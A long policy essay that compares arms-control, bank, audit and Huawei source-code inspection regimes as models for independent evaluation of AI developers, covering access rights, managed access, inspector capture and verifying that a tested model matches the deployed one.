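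Because the inspectors still have not seen what is under the cover, the state must make every reasonable effort to show them that the hidden equipment is unrelated to the accusation. The company might lift part of the cover so that they can follow the pipes, or let them look in from the doorway. If the company refuses every alternative, it keeps its secret, but the inspectors must report how much access they had and how far this allowed them to do their job.

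Random selection is a weaker substitute for full access. If the plant has 40 storerooms and the inspectors choose ten, they have a 25 per cent chance of picking the only one that contains sarin. If five rooms contain it, the chance of picking at least one is about 78 per cent. Random selection is better at detecting a large stockpile than a few flasks, which is tolerable when the concern is a military arsenal.

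More seriously, an analysis limited to listed chemicals can miss weapons that are not on the lists. The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after one of them was used to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. OpenAI's claim-by-claim assessments can likewise miss problems outside the claims being checked.

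The rules on reporting are stricter than those AI developers have accepted. The inspected state can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The state also sees a draft within 20 days and may propose changes, which the OPCW should adopt where possible, though the final decision is the OPCW's. In METR's pilot and the Hugging Face investigation, the companies decided which non-public facts the evaluators could publish. However, the chemical inspectors' report goes to governments, and the public has no right to see it.

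### A power that states have not used

As far as the public record shows, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW has practiced them in exercises, but these inspections, the strongest right of access in arms control, have not been tested on a government that is trying to hide something.

Syria is evidence against the explanation that challenge inspections go unused because the threat of them deters cheating. It joined the treaty in 2013, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation later held it responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Even then, no member requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW relied on fact-finding missions, which required Syria's cooperation, and on samples and witnesses from outside government territory. Britain also chose a milder procedure after the Salisbury poisoning, inviting OPCW experts to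 confirm its identification of the poison instead of demanding entry to a Russian laboratory.

The accuser also takes a risk. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a site hides a weapon, and thinks inspectors would have a 40 per cent chance of finding proof if it does. The chance of proof is then only 28 per cent (0.7 × 0.4). If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still think it 58 per cent likely that the site hides a weapon (0.42 ÷ 0.72), but the accused state will announce that the OPCW has cleared it. The accuser will also have revealed some of its intelligence and invited a challenge in return.

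An inspection right that only a rival can invoke may therefore go unused. Anthropic, for example, might hesitate to demand an inspection of OpenAI even if an agreement between them allowed it.

### Nuclear inspectors and the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect a state without waiting for an accusation. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements that let the IAEA check the nuclear material they declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider rights.

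The most important is complementary access, a visit to check that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or to resolve a question about its declarations. Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that inspectors must give 24 hours' notice to visit "any location specified by the Agency" outside the declared sites. For certain inspections at declared facilities, they must give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

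| | Challenge inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| **Who starts it** | Another member state | The IAEA |
| **Usual minimum notice** | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | 24 hours, or two at some declared facilities |
| **What managed access protects** | National security and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons | Information useful to bomb-makers, safety and security arrangements, commercial secrets |
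| **Limit on that protection** | The state must try to answer the concern by other means | The IAEA must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there |
| **Objections to inspectors** | When the OPCW proposes them, but not after notice of an inspection | Within three months of the IAEA's proposal |

Complementary access has become routine because the IAEA chooses the visits itself. A state can receive inspectors without anyone accusing it of anything, so admitting them is less humiliating.

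A state may have a legitimate reason to reject an inspector, such as suspecting that the person works for a foreign intelligence service, but it can also use this right to quietly obstruct inspections. Safeguards agreements let states withdraw their approval of inspectors later, and in September 2023 Iran did this to several at once. The IAEA said that they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. The agreement formally allowed Iran to do this, but the people who best understood its enrichment plants could no longer enter them. The protocol limits one form of delay by requiring a state to process inspectors' credentials within a month, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

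### Devices that report only pass or fail

An information barrier applies managed access to a single measurement. The device takes a detailed reading of an object but shows the inspector only whether the object passed a test, usually with a green or red light. Governments have developed these devices mainly for nuclear disarmament. An inspector verifying that warheads are dismantled must know that each container holds a real warhead, but a full radiation reading would reveal how to build one.

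Some barriers test for general properties. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a system that measured a plutonium weapon component. It reported on six properties, including whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. Britain and Norway later built a simpler barrier together, and in 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a warhead, using radioactive cobalt as a stand-in for it. These trials showed that a machine could produce a useful result without displaying the data behind it. But a cheat could pass such a test with a lump of suitable plutonium.

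Cheating is harder when inspectors compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Researchers at Princeton have developed a way to do this in which the secret measurement never exists in readable form. Neutrons pass through the object to a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 400 neutrons through to one detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with about 600 counts, and preloads the others so that a genuine warhead would bring each of them to about 1,000 too. If all the detectors end near 1,000, the object matches, and the inspector has learned nothing about the 400. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through, that detector ends near 1,100. The extra 100 is about three times the normal random variation (√1,000 ≈ 32), so the fake is likely to fail.

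The host could try to load false numbers that would let a fake warhead pass. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the accepted warhead and which to use on the object under test. In 2016 the researchers showed that the method could distinguish arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, but they did not test it on a warhead.

The remaining problem is that both sides must trust the device. The host fears that it could contain a hidden recorder, while the inspector fears that it could show a green light whatever it measures. The two sides can build several identical copies together from simple parts, and the inspector can pick one at random to take home and dismantle. No arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is real.

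### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

Managed access keeps inspectors from seeing too much of a site, but in Iraq the inspectors' own organisation became a channel for foreign intelligence. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying them.

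Iraq moved documents and equipment to hide them from the inspectors, so UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of the units that hid them, which required American help. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could also help the United States find him. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the operation for its own purposes. *The Washington Post* reported in March that American agents had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling the commission. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had helped any government to spy.

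UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes whose targets included Iraqi security units. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, often as an excuse for obstructing them, and the newspaper reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. Disarmament inspectors did not return for almost four years, partly because of the spying but also because Iraq wanted an end to economic sanctions.

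In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. The UN now employed and paid the inspectors, who could not take instructions from governments. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them information in return. The new rules made expertise harder to get, because many of the people who knew most about Iraq's weapons worked for the governments from which UNMOVIC now had to stay independent.

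UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq anyway, and their own search afterwards found no stockpiles either. Better staffing had given the inspectors a stronger claim to neutrality, but governments could still reject their findings.

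### Iran in 2026

A similar suspicion has affected the IAEA's work in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In November, the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had spared. The next day, after the board adopted a resolution on Iran, Iran ended the agreement it had signed in Cairo on how inspections should resume. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the inspectors stopped work.

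After that, inspectors reached only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes a visit there from 1 to 3 June, and inspectors returned in September. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reports that the IAEA inspected nowhere else in Iran in the latest quarter. Bomb damage cannot explain all of this, because the June 2025 attacks spared 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities, and only three of those are at Bushehr.

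The IAEA has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors account for material between visits. Before the first attacks, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which it had verified 432.9. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. With further enrichment, the stock could be enough for as many as ten nuclear weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The IAEA doesn't know where the stock is. Early in 2026, it saw vehicles in satellite images regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it could not tell from the images what they carried. It also doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan.

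On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he suspected the IAEA of wanting to measure how well American weapons had worked. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but even an honest inspection would show how well they had worked. If inspectors did their job and reported that the uranium had survived in a certain tunnel, they would also give the attackers a target.

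Iran also wanted the IAEA to condemn the attacks. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to do so. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had said in June 2025 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but this did not satisfy Iran. The IAEA proposed a gradual return in its report of 13 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes its hope that "incremental steps" would build confidence for a wider agreement.

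The IAEA's legal position is strong, at least for declared sites. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Its rights elsewhere are weaker because Iran never ratified the Additional Protocol. Iran had applied the protocol voluntarily but stopped in February 2021, and inspectors have had no complementary access since.

Even the binding agreement has been slow to produce consequences. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not report the breach to the UN until September 2026. It waited to give Iran time to cooperate, according to a joint statement by four Western powers in UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Russia and China can veto action in the Security Council, and Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that in November they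 joined Iran in arguing that full inspections must wait for an end to attacks and threats. The referral may therefore add little pressure.

### Physical traces and binding consent

Inspectors who get in can often find traces of material that a state has tried to clean away. In 2003 Iran delayed the IAEA's sampling at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building before allowing it. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium. The particles did not prove that Iran had enriched all of the uranium itself, and further analysis broadly supported its explanation that much of the highly enriched uranium had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad.

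Traces also make it easier to separate evidence from secrets. A wipe test can look for sarin without recording how a company makes insecticide, because the two are different substances. In an AI model, the same weights may hold both a dangerous ability and a valuable trade secret, so equivalent protections for AI secrets are harder to design. Deleting a model also leaves no physical residue for a later visitor to find, so the visitor has to rely on logs and backups, which the developer normally controls.

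Rivals that gave binding consent to inspection have opened sites that neither would have opened alone. Russia and the United States destroyed their declared chemical weapons under OPCW inspection, Russia by 2017 and the United States by 2023. The inspectors could confirm the destruction only of what each country had declared, and Western governments accuse Russia of having kept Novichok agents.

The nuclear rules treat states less equally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the same inspections as other members. The United States signed its own Additional Protocol but can exclude any activity it considers important to national security. Other states can therefore complain of unequal treatment when the United States demands access to their sites.

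States can also withdraw their consent. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Both treaties require about three months' notice before a state leaves, which gives its rivals some time to respond.

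## Financial inspectors: resident in American banks, shut out of China until 2022

An American bank cannot keep out its examiners, whereas Iran could keep the IAEA's inspectors away from its damaged nuclear sites. At the largest banks, examiners work on the premises all year, and Anthropic cites them as a model for its embedded evaluators. Their record shows that inspectors who can see almost everything may still change little. In China and Hong Kong, American inspectors of company audits could not see complete audit files until Congress threatened to expel Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

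### The legal position of a resident examiner

Two agencies supervise most of the largest American banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank and works through regional branches such as the New York Fed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. Since the 1860s, federal law has let examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Fed has similar powers over the institutions it supervises. Every large bank must undergo a full on-site examination at least once a year, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Large banks must pay supervision fees, so they cannot punish a harsh examiner by withholding the money.

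Examiners may also read papers that a bank could not safely show to other outsiders. A lawyer's advice to a client is normally privileged, so an opponent in court cannot demand it, but the client usually loses that protection by showing it to an outsider. Since 2006, a federal exception has let banks give supervisors privileged papers and still withhold them from everyone else. Supervisors claim that they may demand such papers, though some banks dispute this. The exception does not cover AI evaluators. If Anthropic showed METR its lawyers' warnings about a model, it might later have to hand them to someone who was suing it. That risk is a sound reason to exclude privileged papers from METR's access, but legislators could remove that risk.

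In return, examiners keep what they learn secret. Their reports and ratings belong to the agency, and neither the examiner nor the bank may publish them without its permission. News of a bad rating could start a run that destroys the bank, and bankers speak more freely if they expect their words to stay private. But customers and investors cannot find out what the examiners discovered or whether supervisors acted on it.

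Two further rules guard against examiners growing too close to a bank. The agencies move lead examiners to other banks, typically after three to five years. A senior examiner with continuing responsibility for a bank may not take a paid job there for a year after leaving the agency. Regulators can fine anyone who breaks this rule or bar them from banking. The waiting period does not apply to jobs at competing banks, so someone who has examined Goldman Sachs could go straight to Morgan Stanley.

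### Deference inside the banks

In late spring 2009, after the financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, to study systemic risk. Beim (2014) later described the project to the Senate. His confidential report found that some supervisors had offices inside major banks but lacked the initiative to act on what they saw there, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Regulatory capture happens when an industry wins over the officials who are supposed to control it. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark and that he refused.

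The report also describes why examiners might give way despite their legal power. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes its finding that in-house examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often thought "a non-confrontational style" would help. An examiner can demand a 900-page file on a trading strategy, but needs a banker to explain it. Even if a statute gave AI evaluators access to every document, they would similarly depend on engineers to explain the contents.

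Beim's interviews at the New York Fed show that staff there thought they were too deferential, but not that working inside the banks made them so. Examiners also told him how demoralising it was when their managers failed to support them after a bank complained, which could happen to examiners based at headquarters too.

Carmen Segarra's recordings let the public hear resident examiners at work. The New York Fed placed Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years in compliance, at Goldman Sachs in November 2011. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* reports that she secretly recorded about 46 hours before she left in May 2012. On the recordings, the senior Fed official at Goldman calls one of the bank's deals "legal but shady", according to This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. His team questioned Goldman about the deal. Afterwards, one of them suggested telling the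 bank that the questions were not a criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such things.

The New York Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. She claimed it was retaliating because she would not back down from a negative finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this. According to ProPublica, a judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the statute she had used, so no court has decided who was right. The recordings are better evidence of how examiners talked to a bank than of why she lost her job.

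Having many examiners in a bank did not solve the problem either. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that about 110 Fed and OCC examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, where traders in the chief investment office had just lost billions of dollars on derivatives. The losses eventually exceeded $6 billion. Fed experts had recommended a full examination of that office in 2009, but the New York Fed never carried it out, according to a report by the Fed's inspector general that National Review describes, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The inspector general also found that the New York Fed had lost much of its knowledge of the office in a 2011 staff reorganisation. Rotating out examiners who have been at a bank too long to be tough on it carries the same risk, because they may be the only ones who remember an unfinished inquiry.

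At a November 2014 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley compared a supervisor to a fire warden, who helps keep a building from burning down. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted supervisors to act like police officers on the beat. A supervisor who acts like a fire warden needs the bank's cooperation and has little reason to embarrass it. That works well when the bank also fears the risk, but less well when the bank profits from the dangerous practice.

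### Silicon Valley Bank's open warnings

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023. It was too small for a resident team like JPMorgan's, but the San Francisco Fed had supervisors who focused on it. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave the Senate a chronology later that month, and the Fed added detail in its review.

| Date | What supervisors found or did |
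|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Made six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors on demand |
| May 2022 | Made three findings about board oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating for management and began preparing an informal enforcement agreement |
| October and November 2022 | Raised concerns about the bank's exposure to rising interest rates, then made a formal finding |
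| March 2023 | Had still not completed the enforcement agreement when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day and the bank failed |

When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's directors and managers. It also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the weaknesses they found.

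The supervisors could have restricted the bank's business or fined it, but they kept gathering evidence. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, quotes Barr's view that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy" had impeded supervision. Barr led the review and had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, so he had an interest in blaming an earlier change of policy. But the list of open findings does not depend on his judgement, and it suggests that the bank did not fear its examiners.

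Supervision also prevents failures that nobody hears about, so famous failures make it look worse than it is. *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr 2025) cites research that more closely supervised banks are safer and just as profitable. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists then at the New York Fed, tested this by comparing the largest banks in each Fed district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of the same size in districts where others are larger. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly. This comparison is better evidence of how examiners affect banks' behavior than a few scandals are, though it measures the effect of closer supervision in general, not of resident teams.

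US bank regulators still have the legal power to examine banks but have become less willing to use it. Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) reports that agencies had postponed, narrowed or cancelled examinations and were using fewer formal notices, mostly on matters outside core finance. In November 2025 the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. If a bank's internal auditors are rated satisfactory and confirm that the bank has fixed a problem, examiners should close the matter without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*.

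The failure of Silicon Valley Bank supports both sides of the argument over these changes. Its supervisors made findings about board oversight six months before they made a formal finding on interest rates, the risk that ruined the bank. That supports officials who think supervision has come to focus too much on paperwork. But narrower examinations and fewer formal notices would not have made the bank act on the 31 findings it already had.

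### China's secrecy objection

Until 2022 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not complete any inspection in China. Congress created the regulator in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. Its inspectors read a firm's working papers and question its staff to see whether the firm had enough evidence to approve the accounts, but they don't repeat the audit. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

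Hundreds of Chinese companies sold shares in New York, but Chinese law restricted what their auditors could show foreigners. China Briefing's *US Audit Breakthrough May Prevent Chinese Company Delistings* explains that the authorities cited national security. They would allow access only under a cooperative agreement, then took positions that prevented one from being completed or carried out. The authorities also insisted on reviewing the audit papers first, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021), so an inspector could never know what was missing.

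China's secrecy objection had some basis, since the audit files of a state oil company might describe reserves or contracts with the armed forces. But China applied it so broadly that it also protected ordinary accounting. YJ Fischer, who headed the international office of the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argued in May 2022 that the claim about security material in audit papers was "questionable at best". If a few companies were too sensitive to inspect, she said, they could leave the American exchanges and let the others comply.

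### The threat to delist

American officials tried for nearly 20 years to gain access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which increased the consequences of refusing access. Each year the PCAOB would determine whether a foreign authority was preventing complete inspections. After three such determinations in a row, the SEC would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that had used the blocked auditors throughout. The PCAOB made its first determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021.

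The threatened ban covered roughly 200 companies worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. The Chinese government controlled access, but refusing it would have hurt Chinese companies and their shareholders, which gave the companies a reason to press the government to give way. A ban would also have hurt American investors who held the shares. Officials with discretion might therefore have kept postponing it, but the law required the SEC to impose it once the PCAOB had made its determinations.

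China signed a Statement of Protocol with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the law had "likely prompted" China to agree. China had other reasons to settle, since its economy was slowing and its companies wanted foreign capital, but it had gone years with such reasons without reaching an agreement.

Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for China to sign. The PCAOB inspects audits of past years, and it insisted that it must still be able to select audits of companies that had left. Otherwise, the companies with the most to hide could have avoided inspection by leaving, much as a developer could have left METR's pilot.

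### The protocol and its first test

PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement sets out three terms. The PCAOB spent that autumn testing each term rather than accepting China's signature as proof of access.

| Term | Test between September and November 2022 |
|---|---|
| The PCAOB alone selects the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities | It chose two firms and five audits, and later added three more |
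| Inspectors see complete working papers and keep what they need | They read thousands of pages and asked for two transfers of documents, both of which arrived on time |
| The PCAOB has direct access to everyone involved in an audit, for interviews and testimony | It gave China's securities regulator a list of witnesses in August and finished taking their testimony on 11 November |

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. They deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. Easier files would have revealed little about whether China would keep its word. The PCAOB reported that China had not withheld or redacted anything, and on 15 December it withdrew its determinations from the year before.

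China did get some protection. Inspectors could read certain items, such as personal data, but not copy them. China's regulator also said the interviews took place with its participation and assistance. A Chinese auditor may well have been careful in front of a Chinese official, so "direct access" did not necessarily mean the kind of private conversation the Red Cross insists on.

In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen, in mainland China, and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

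Seven out of eight is a high rate even for a small sample. About 40 per cent of audits had such deficiencies across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected for 2022. If each of the eight audits had carried that risk independently, the chance of finding deficiencies in seven or more would have been less than 1 per cent. But the PCAOB chose these audits partly because they looked difficult, so the rate may not be representative of the two firms' work as a whole. PCAOB (2023) cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable among firms. The PCAOB also considered the findings normal for a first inspection, which suggests that the long exclusion had left ordinary faults uncorrected, not that Chinese auditors were uniquely bad.

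### From findings to remedies

The PCAOB's rules put more pressure on an accounting firm to correct its faults than Silicon Valley Bank faced. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year, then publishes them if the firm has not corrected the problems to the board's satisfaction. Bank supervisors cannot easily copy this, because publishing a bank's weaknesses might start a run. But they could automatically impose some other penalty, such as a limit on growth, when a bank is late in fixing a problem.

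In November 2023, the PCAOB fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

Bank supervisors have heavier penalties than the PCAOB, including the power to remove managers, but they used them late or not at all, partly because each step required someone to decide that a bank deserved it. The delisting law made the penalty for refusing entry automatic, but the threat ended once the inspectors were in. The law would not have punished China if the inspectors had then read the files and done nothing. The two cases therefore do not show that market penalties work while statutory powers fail.

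### Whether access holds in 2026

In December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, strengthening the threat of a ban just after it had worked. China had agreed to a schedule of inspections for 2023 and 2024, according to Orrick (2022). The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether to make new determinations, and its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed none in effect in December 2025.

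Inspections were still taking place in October 2026. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China that month and watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai. He also met China's chief securities regulator and a deputy finance minister. The visit shows that inspectors could work on the mainland, but not whether they still received every file they asked for.

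In 2026, the pressure on the arrangement came largely from Washington. The SEC (2026) approved a $362.1 million budget for the PCAOB, 9.4 per cent less than the year before. The cut included lower pay for board members, but the SEC did not say whether the smaller budget would affect inspections in China.

In July two senior Republicans, John Moolenaar and Rick Scott, urged the SEC to consider keeping companies that the US government links to China's military off American exchanges. They cited the 2020 law among the powers the SEC could use, according to The Tribune's *US lawmakers seek curbs on Chinese companies trading in American markets*. There may be good security reasons for such a ban, but China opened its auditors' files to keep its companies listed, and it would have less reason to keep the files open if the United States expelled those companies anyway.

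## The Huawei evaluation centre: reviewing a supplier's secret source code

In 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened its source code to inspection in Britain so it could keep selling to British phone and broadband companies. China later made a similar bargain over its auditors' files. Source code is the text programmers write. A rival could copy ideas from Huawei's code, and a foreign intelligence agency could search it for ways into phone networks around the world.

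Huawei's relationship with BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, began in 2005, according to The Register's *BT links with Huawei raise national security concerns, say MPs* (2013). To address official worries about Chinese spying or sabotage, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, of whom there were 38 at the end of 2018. Staff had to pass the same security vetting as British intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they passed. Three recruits failed in 2017 and had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

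The building had to satisfy both British officials, who judged it secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters, which approved it to hold all of the company's source code. From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the government, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw threatened the whole country, the centre could delay telling Huawei the details until British networks were protected. It did so in 2019, even though Huawei was paying for the research.

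### Self-policing and the Oversight Board

In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the centre as self-policing and doubted that Huawei employees could work independently enough of headquarters. According to the UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff. At the very least, it wanted stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing staff.

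The government chose the minimum, giving GCHQ the lead in appointing senior managers but leaving the staff on Huawei's payroll. Huawei might well have refused to show its code to employees of a foreign intelligence agency. In 2014 newspapers reported that the American National Security Agency, a close partner of GCHQ, had broken into Huawei's servers.

An Oversight Board began work in early 2014. Its first chairman was Ciaran Martin, a GCHQ official who later led the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency's cyber-security arm. A senior Huawei executive was his deputy, and other members came from government departments, BT, Vodafone, Huawei's British business and the evaluation centre. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a disagreement, so Huawei could argue against a finding but not block it.

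Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for the audit, though Huawei's deputy chairman had to agree to the choice of auditor. The auditors examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of products and reporting, but not who could get into its building or computers. Someone at Huawei with secret access to those computers could have read the centre's findings early without the auditors noticing. The NCSC separately reviewed the staff's technical skill, which it repeatedly called world-class.

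### Matching the code to the software in use

Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a compiler and other build tools produce from source code. The centre could read Huawei's source code, but it also needed to know that the binaries in British networks came from that code. Otherwise Huawei could have shown it clean code and shipped something else, or accidentally shipped a version the centre had never read.

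A reproducible build can show whether the centre has read the code that runs on Huawei's equipment. Suppose Huawei gives the centre the source code for a router and the exact tools used to build the software. The centre builds the software itself and calculates the resulting file's fingerprint, a number that changes completely if any part of the file changes. A phone company calculates the fingerprint of the file on a router in its network. If the fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical, and the centre has read the right code.

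If the phone company's fingerprint begins 07be instead, the files differ, perhaps only because a build tool writes the current time into every file. A mismatch therefore does not prove deceit, but until someone explains it, the centre cannot say what the router is running. The centre was willing to accept small differences that Huawei could explain, and called this looser standard binary equivalence. Even files that match exactly can contain the same mistakes, and a rigged compiler could add the same hidden instructions to both builds, so the centre also had to examine the tools.

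The centre first tried this test in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it in 2017. The centre had therefore spent years reviewing incomplete code, though the Board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything.

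The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) concluded that, even though the centre had the full code, nobody could be confident that the code it held was the code in British networks. By early 2018, Huawei and the centre had made only one of four trial products build repeatably, and no British phone company could use that version. According to the report, builds were hard to repeat because Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its tools could produce different files from the same code, and components with the same version number could differ significantly.

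By examining the binaries, the centre also found problems that the source code could disguise. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, because unsafe ones may not check whether the data fits, which can let an attacker take over the equipment. In the code for a 4G base station, the centre found lines that redefined a safe function as an unsafe one. A reviewer would see the approved name, but the compiler would insert the forbidden function. On one circuit board that handled outside traffic, the binary contained more than 600 calls to unsafe copying functions, about 11 per cent of all its calls to copying functions. The Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

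### Is the AI model examined the one in use?

AI evaluators also need to know whether the model they tested is the one customers use. In 2023, for example, METR never had the final version of GPT-4. An evaluator cannot normally check this by retraining the model, because training is very expensive and tiny variations in the calculations can produce different weights from the same data. But an evaluator with access to the weights can take a fingerprint of the file it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the file serving customers. Like the information barriers used in nuclear disarmament, this comparison can confirm a match without revealing the weights themselves.

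The check is harder for AI in one respect, because a model such as ChatGPT runs on computers that the developer controls. British phone companies had Huawei's equipment in their own networks, so someone other than Huawei could take the fingerprint. An AI developer could give evaluators the fingerprint of the model they tested while serving customers a different one. To detect this, evaluators would need to take the fingerprint from the machines that serve customers, or rely on hardware that proves which file is running.

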